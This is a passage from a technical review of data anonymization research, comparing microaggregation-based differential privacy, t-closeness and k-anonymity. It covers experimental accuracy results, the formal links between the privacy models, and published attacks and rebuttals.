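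The noise depends on the spread within each cluster instead of the full range, so the limit of Δ/k on the total shift no longer helps. In the domain-based version, the noise is at least half the standard amount, so the limit keeps the privacy loss for the averages within 2ε.

If everyone in a cluster has the same value, the cluster-based formula gives zero and the publisher adds no noise. An exact 0 among noisy interest incomes would then reveal that everyone in that cluster has no interest income.

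### Accuracy in the 2025 experiments

Soria-Comas and colleagues tested both versions on nine attributes of the Census file and on a file describing 4,898 white wines. They set ε to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and averaged the results of ten runs.

With plain Laplace noise, the masked data were close to random at all three values of ε. Individual ranking under standard differential privacy did better, and the domain-based version was only slightly more accurate. The cluster-based version reduced the squared error by several orders of magnitude. At ε = 0.01, its error was similar to that of the other two averaging methods at ε = 1 with large clusters. It worked best with clusters of 5 to 15 records, since the loss of detail in larger clusters outweighed the reduction in noise.

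They also trained random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on the first 66% of the records after masking, and tested them on the remaining original records. On the Census file, the task was to predict whether a person's net earnings from a business or farm exceeded 30,000. They measured accuracy with the F-measure, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The table shows roughly how far the best results fell below those of a model trained on the original data.

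| ε | Domain-based version | Cluster-based version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | no loss |

The task on the wine file was to identify wines with a quality score above 6. At ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, the cluster-based version performed as well as the original data, and slightly better for some cluster sizes. Soria-Comas and colleagues suggest that a little noise in the training data can help a model generalize.

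The masked data are useful for these tasks, but the noise in the cluster-based version is too small to guarantee ε = 0.01 or 0.1, so the results do not show that such accuracy is possible at those values.

### Comparisons with synthetic data

A publisher can also fit a statistical model under differential privacy and release artificial records drawn from it. Sánchez and colleagues discussed one such method, PrivBayes, in 2015 but did not test it. They expected PrivBayes to lose its advantage when an attribute depends about equally on all the others. The 2025 experiments compared the new versions only with plain Laplace noise and individual ranking. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of the microaggregation methods against differentially private synthetic data.

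*Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2025) offers tools that would suit such a test. Using synthetic versions of an Austrian income survey, Thees, Müller and Templ compare ways to chart several measures of risk and usefulness at once. They warn against using their results to rank the synthetic data generators, and say that the charts also work for traditional masking.

Their charts highlight a release if no other release is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. With many measures, few releases can beat another on all of them, so Thees and colleagues combine the measures into one score for risk and one for usefulness. The outcome then depends on how the analyst scales and combines the measures.

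## How t-closeness relates to differential privacy, and how the authors now judge both models

Besides developing the microaggregation method, the Tarragona group found a formal link between the two families of privacy models. The link is t-closeness, an extension of k-anonymity that limits attribute disclosure, such as the exposure of the three diabetes patients in the clinic's table.

An earlier remedy, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least l well-represented confidential values. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez show that a group can meet this requirement and still reveal a lot about its members. Suppose 1% of the people in a data set have a disease. A group in which half of them have it is as diverse as possible, yet an intruder who places someone in that group now estimates a 50% chance that the person has the disease, up from 1%. t-closeness instead requires the distribution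 of the confidential attribute in every group to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole data set.

### Measuring the distance by ratios

Researchers usually measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. If 10% of the data set and 15% of a group have a disease, the distance is 0.05. It is also 0.05 if the shares are 1% and 6%, although the second group reveals much more about its members.

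Soria Comas replaced this in the thesis with a distance based on ratios, and Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2015), in *From t-Closeness to Differential Privacy and Vice Versa in Data Anonymization*, kept it. For two distributions P and Q, the distance is the largest value that

P(S)/Q(S) or Q(S)/P(S)

takes over all sets S of possible values. If the attribute has a finite list of values, it is enough to check each value separately. In the example, the ratio is 15/10 = 1.5 for having the disease and 90/85, or about 1.06, for not having it, so the distance is 1.5. Identical distributions have a distance of 1 rather than 0.

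Differential privacy limits the same kind of ratio to exp(ε), so a distance of 1.5 corresponds to ε = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With shares of 1% and 6%, the distance is 6 and ε is about 1.8.

The ratio becomes infinite if a group lacks a value that occurs elsewhere in the file. That is almost inevitable for an attribute like income, so the publisher first sorts the incomes into buckets and publishes only each record's bucket. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas illustrate this with twelve values in three buckets of four. The records form three groups of four, each with two records from one bucket and one from each of the others. Every bucket holds a third of the data set but either half or a quarter of a group, so the largest ratio is 1.5.

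They recommend t + 1 buckets of equal size. Each group can then over-represent one bucket by the full factor t, which makes it easier to group people with similar quasi-identifiers. For small ε the buckets become very coarse. At t = exp(0.1), about 1.1, the formula gives roughly two buckets, so the release shows only whether an income is in the lower or upper half. A publisher can use more buckets if every group draws evenly from all of them, but the people in each group will then have less in common.

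### From t-closeness to differential privacy

The thesis argues that exp(ε)-closeness gives ε-differential privacy for the confidential attribute if the intruder knows nothing about it except its overall distribution. For example, before the release, such an intruder can only assume that a patient has a disease with 10% probability. After finding the patient's group, the intruder raises this to 15%, an increase by a factor of 1.5, which is within the limit of exp(ε) for ε = 0.41.

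The 2015 paper requires exp(ε/2)-closeness instead, because differential privacy compares two data sets and the patient may belong to a group in both. If 15% of the group have the disease in one data set and 6.7% in the other, each share is within a factor of 1.5 of the overall 10%, but the two shares differ by a factor of 2.25. A distance of 1.5 therefore gives ε = 0.81, twice the figure in the thesis. In 2025, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez still cited the earlier result, which does not halve ε.

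Both results limit how much one intruder's beliefs about one person can change. This is not differential privacy in the usual sense, which a method without randomness satisfies only if it publishes the same thing for every possible file. To extend the results to the whole file, Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas appeal to parallel composition, as the thesis did for the microaggregation method. The same objection applies, because what the release reveals about one person depends on everyone in that person's group, so a change to one record can affect many answers.

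The assumption about the intruder's knowledge is also essential. Suppose a file covers ten people and an intruder knows the diagnoses of nine. A t-close release preserves the overall distribution, so the intruder can remove the nine known diagnoses and see which one is left. In a larger file split into groups of ten, the intruder only needs to know the diagnoses of the other nine people in the target's group. If the values are bucketed, the intruder learns the target's bucket instead of the exact value.

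Soria Comas acknowledges that the intruder's gain, as differential privacy measures it, is then infinite. Larger groups make the attack harder but make the data less accurate. The thesis also suggests hiding the groups by shuffling the confidential values within them, but someone who knows every value in the file except one can still find the last by elimination. Differential privacy is designed to withstand such an intruder, so Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas accept that their result does not hold in general.

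### From differential privacy to t-closeness

The link from differential privacy to t-closeness needs no assumption about what the intruder knows. The publisher makes the quasi-identifiers k-anonymous and the confidential values ε-differentially private. Because the noise is random, the masked values in one group may be unusually high by chance, and no proof can rule that out. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas therefore define stochastic t-closeness, which compares the probability distributions from which the masked values are drawn, not the released values themselves.

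For a file of n records, with |E| the number of records in a group E, they state that the release satisfies stochastic t-closeness with

t = max over E of (|E|/n) × (1 + ((n − |E| − 1)/|E|) × exp(ε)).

The −1 appears to be a slip, because their proof leads to n − |E|. With two records in groups of one, the printed formula gives t = 0.5, although this distance can never be less than 1. The corrected formula simplifies to

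t = max over E of |E|/n + (1 − |E|/n) × exp(ε).

Each group is part of the data set, so that part matches the group exactly, while the rest can differ from it by a factor of up to exp(ε). With 1,080 records, groups of 30 and ε = 1, t is 2.67, just below exp(1) = 2.72. In practice, t is close to exp(ε) unless each group makes up a large share of the data set.

This greatly improved on a 2013 result in *On the Connection between t-Closeness and Differential Privacy for Data Releases*, where Domingo-Ferrer reached a group of k records by removing the other n − k from the file one at a time. Each removal contributed a factor of exp(ε), so for the same file the total factor is exp(1,050), which has more than 450 digits.

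In *When Differential Privacy Implies Syntactic Privacy* (2022), Ekenstedt, Ong and colleagues presented a framework for deciding when a mechanism built for one privacy model also satisfies another. They say they were the first to show how differential privacy and t-closeness can be interpreted in terms of each other. The Tarragona group had published links in both directions by 2015, so that claim can only hold for the particular generalizations that Ekenstedt and colleagues introduce. They also report that using one mechanism for both models preserves more utility than using a separate mechanism for each.

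### Microaggregation for t-closeness

The group also developed practical algorithms for t-closeness. In *t-Closeness through Microaggregation*, Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2015) average the quasi-identifiers within each cluster and leave the confidential values unchanged. This is difficult because t-closeness needs each cluster to reflect the whole range of confidential values, but people with similar quasi-identifiers often have similar confidential values.

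They compare three algorithms. One runs ordinary microaggregation and then merges clusters until all of them satisfy t-closeness. Another swaps records in and out of each cluster as it forms, and merges clusters only if swapping fails. The third starts from the confidential attribute. It sorts the records by income, say, and cuts the list into k equal parts. Each cluster then takes one record from every part, chosen for similar quasi-identifiers. The earth mover's distance of such a cluster is at most

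(n − k)/(2(n − 1)k),

so the publisher can work out the necessary cluster size in advance.

The table shows the average cluster size on the 1,080 Census records, with federal income tax as the confidential attribute and a minimum cluster size of 2.

| t | Merging | Swapping | Confidential attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,080 | 216 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 120 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.13 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
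| 0.25 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

At t = 0.01, merging puts everyone in a single cluster, which removes all differences in the quasi-identifiers. Starting from the confidential attribute also lost the least information, on this file and on 23,435 patient records from a Californian hospital. The advantage shrank when the confidential attribute was strongly correlated with the quasi-identifiers.

These results use the earth mover's distance, so they imply nothing about ε. A cluster of ten exact incomes lacks almost every income in the file, so its ratio distance is infinite. If the publisher released only which part of the sorted list each income falls in, every cluster would contain one record from each part and the ratio would be exactly 1. An intruder without other knowledge would then learn nothing from finding a person's cluster.

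### The 2025 case against differential privacy

By October 2025, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez were more critical of differential privacy than the group's earlier attempts to combine the models might suggest. They argue that, for published records, a small ε ruins the data, while a large ε guarantees so little that the publisher must still measure the risk. They report that many applications use a large ε, sometimes above 50, and that in most of these the data are described as protected without being tested.

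Differential privacy guarantees little when ε is large. Suppose an intruder knows every other record in a file and believes there is a 10% chance that the remaining person has a disease. A differentially private release can raise that to at most 10.9% at ε = 0.1, 23% at ε = 1, and 99.96% at ε = 10. The actual risk at ε = 10 may be far lower, but only testing the release can show that.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez go further and argue that any ε above zero calls for testing, because only ε = 0 makes the outputs perfectly indistinguishable. This is hard to accept, since a limit of 10.9% is informative without any test, and k-anonymity also leaves an intruder a chance of up to 1/k of re-identifying a record.

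Their comparison of which records each model masks is more persuasive. Differential privacy adds as much noise to a record that resembles hundreds of others as it does to an outlier. k-anonymity needs to change only those records whose combination of quasi-identifier values fewer than k people share, and it changes all of them whatever the value of k. With a large ε, the noise may barely change the most exposed records.

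They recommend two variants to publishers who want to stay with differential privacy. One is metric differential privacy, which makes similar records harder to tell apart than very different ones. The other is the group's own individual differential privacy. They repeat the claim that it protects individuals against identity and attribute disclosure as well as the standard definition does, but they don't discuss the reconstruction attack that Protivash and colleagues had presented in response to that claim.

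### Undoing minimal generalization

k-anonymity has faced attacks of its own. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, studied minimal generalization, in which the publisher makes values no coarser than k-anonymity requires. The fact that the publisher stopped there is itself a clue. Suppose k = 2 and the release hides whether the two people in a group smoke. If both smoked or neither did, the publisher could have left the answer in place, so exactly one of them must be a smoker.

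Cohen proved that such clues can be enough to reverse the masking, an attack called downcoding. For every k, there are data distributions and category hierarchies for which any minimal method lets an intruder recover more detail on three eighths of the attributes in a constant fraction of the records, with near certainty. If the attributes can take enough different values, the attack reaches every attribute of every record with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Because these distributions were specially constructed, the results show that k-anonymity alone does not rule out such failures, but they do not show how often the failures happen.

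Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that hardly anyone uses minimal generalization, because finding it is computationally hard. Practical algorithms use coarser categories and delete some records, and an intruder can't reverse either step. They say an intruder can't reverse averaging either. The reply fairly describes what the theorems cover, but an intruder who knows enough about the group can reverse an average. The average age of the three younger patients in the clinic's table is 31, so anyone who knows that two of them are 28 and 31 can calculate that the third is 34.

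### Probabilistic k-anonymity

They concede that the definition of k-anonymity permits vulnerable methods, and propose replacing it with probabilistic k-anonymity, which Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer introduced in 2012. Under this definition, an intruder who has the published file, knows the masking method and holds any external file of named people must have at most a 1/k probability of linking a person to the right record. Values no longer have to repeat across records.

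One way to do this is to group similar records into clusters of k and shuffle the quasi-identifiers within each cluster. In the clinic's older group, the 52-year-old's age and postcode might end up next to depression, the 57-year-old's next to asthma and the 59-year-old's next to hypertension. Every age in the file is still exact, so the averages and variances of the quasi-identifiers do not change. An intruder who finds the 52-year-old's row has a one in three chance of seeing the right diagnosis.

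The new definition excludes any method that an intruder can reverse beyond the 1/k limit. It also still holds after post-processing, while ordinary k-anonymity may not. For example, if someone deletes one record from a group of exactly k, the file is no longer k-anonymous, although the intruder has learned nothing new.

The publisher still has to prove that a method meets the limit. Soria Comas's thesis proves this for shuffling, but assumes that the external file contains no confidential values. If the file might contain them, those attributes must also count as quasi-identifiers. Shuffling also does not protect the younger patients, who all have diabetes, so Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez recommend adding l-diversity or t-closeness. If the clusters depend only on the quasi-identifiers, an intruder who knows the algorithm can run it on the published values and recover the groups. An intruder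 who also knows two of the three older patients' diagnoses can then work out the third.

### Overlapping releases

Probabilistic k-anonymity does not prevent disclosure when releases are combined. Suppose a patient attends two hospitals, and each publishes a 3-anonymous file. In one file the patient's group has asthma, diabetes and migraine. In the other it has asthma, hypertension and depression. If both hospitals recorded the same condition, it must be asthma, so the two files together disclose the diagnosis.

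Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez concede this and consider k-anonymity unsuitable for repeated releases about the same people. They also accept that no other model does better than differential privacy here, because its budgets add up to a known total. But they caution that the protection weakens exponentially as the total grows, and that in practice budgets of 1 or less have added up to two- or three-digit totals. This is a reason to limit releases, but k-anonymity gives publishers no such total to track.

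### Whether one model should replace the other

Clifton and Tassa, in *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy*, had earlier argued that syntactic anonymity suits the release of whole data sets, whereas differential privacy suits analyses in which the data stay with their owner. By syntactic anonymity they mean k-anonymity and its extensions, which set conditions on the form of the published data. They consider the attacks on k-anonymity real but believe researchers can address them without abandoning the approach.

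Their practical objection to differential privacy is that ε is hard to set as a matter of policy. A regulator can understand a risk of "one in ten" without seeing the data, but the risk that a given ε allows depends on the query, the data and the wider population. They also warn that if protected data are too inaccurate to use, organizations will share more revealing data under contract instead, as often happens with American health records. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez similarly assign the two models different uses, and regard interactive queries as the only setting where differential privacy has combined useful answers with a meaningful ε.

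Damien Desfontaines takes the opposite view of k-anonymity's prospects. In the doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines writes that anonymization researchers no longer widely use syntactic definitions such as k-anonymity, though some remain useful. These definitions can be checked from the published file alone. Desfontaines considers this their basic mistake, because what a file reveals depends on the process that produced it. Desfontaines concludes that no better condition on the output can fix this and that the definition has to apply to the process, as in differential privacy.

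In Cohen's attack, for example, the intruder exploits the knowledge that the publisher generalized as little as possible. Probabilistic k-anonymity is consistent with much of that argument, because it also takes the masking method into account and assumes that the intruder knows it. The two sides still disagree about whether a publisher can safely assume limits on what else the intruder knows, including what other organizations have published about the same people.
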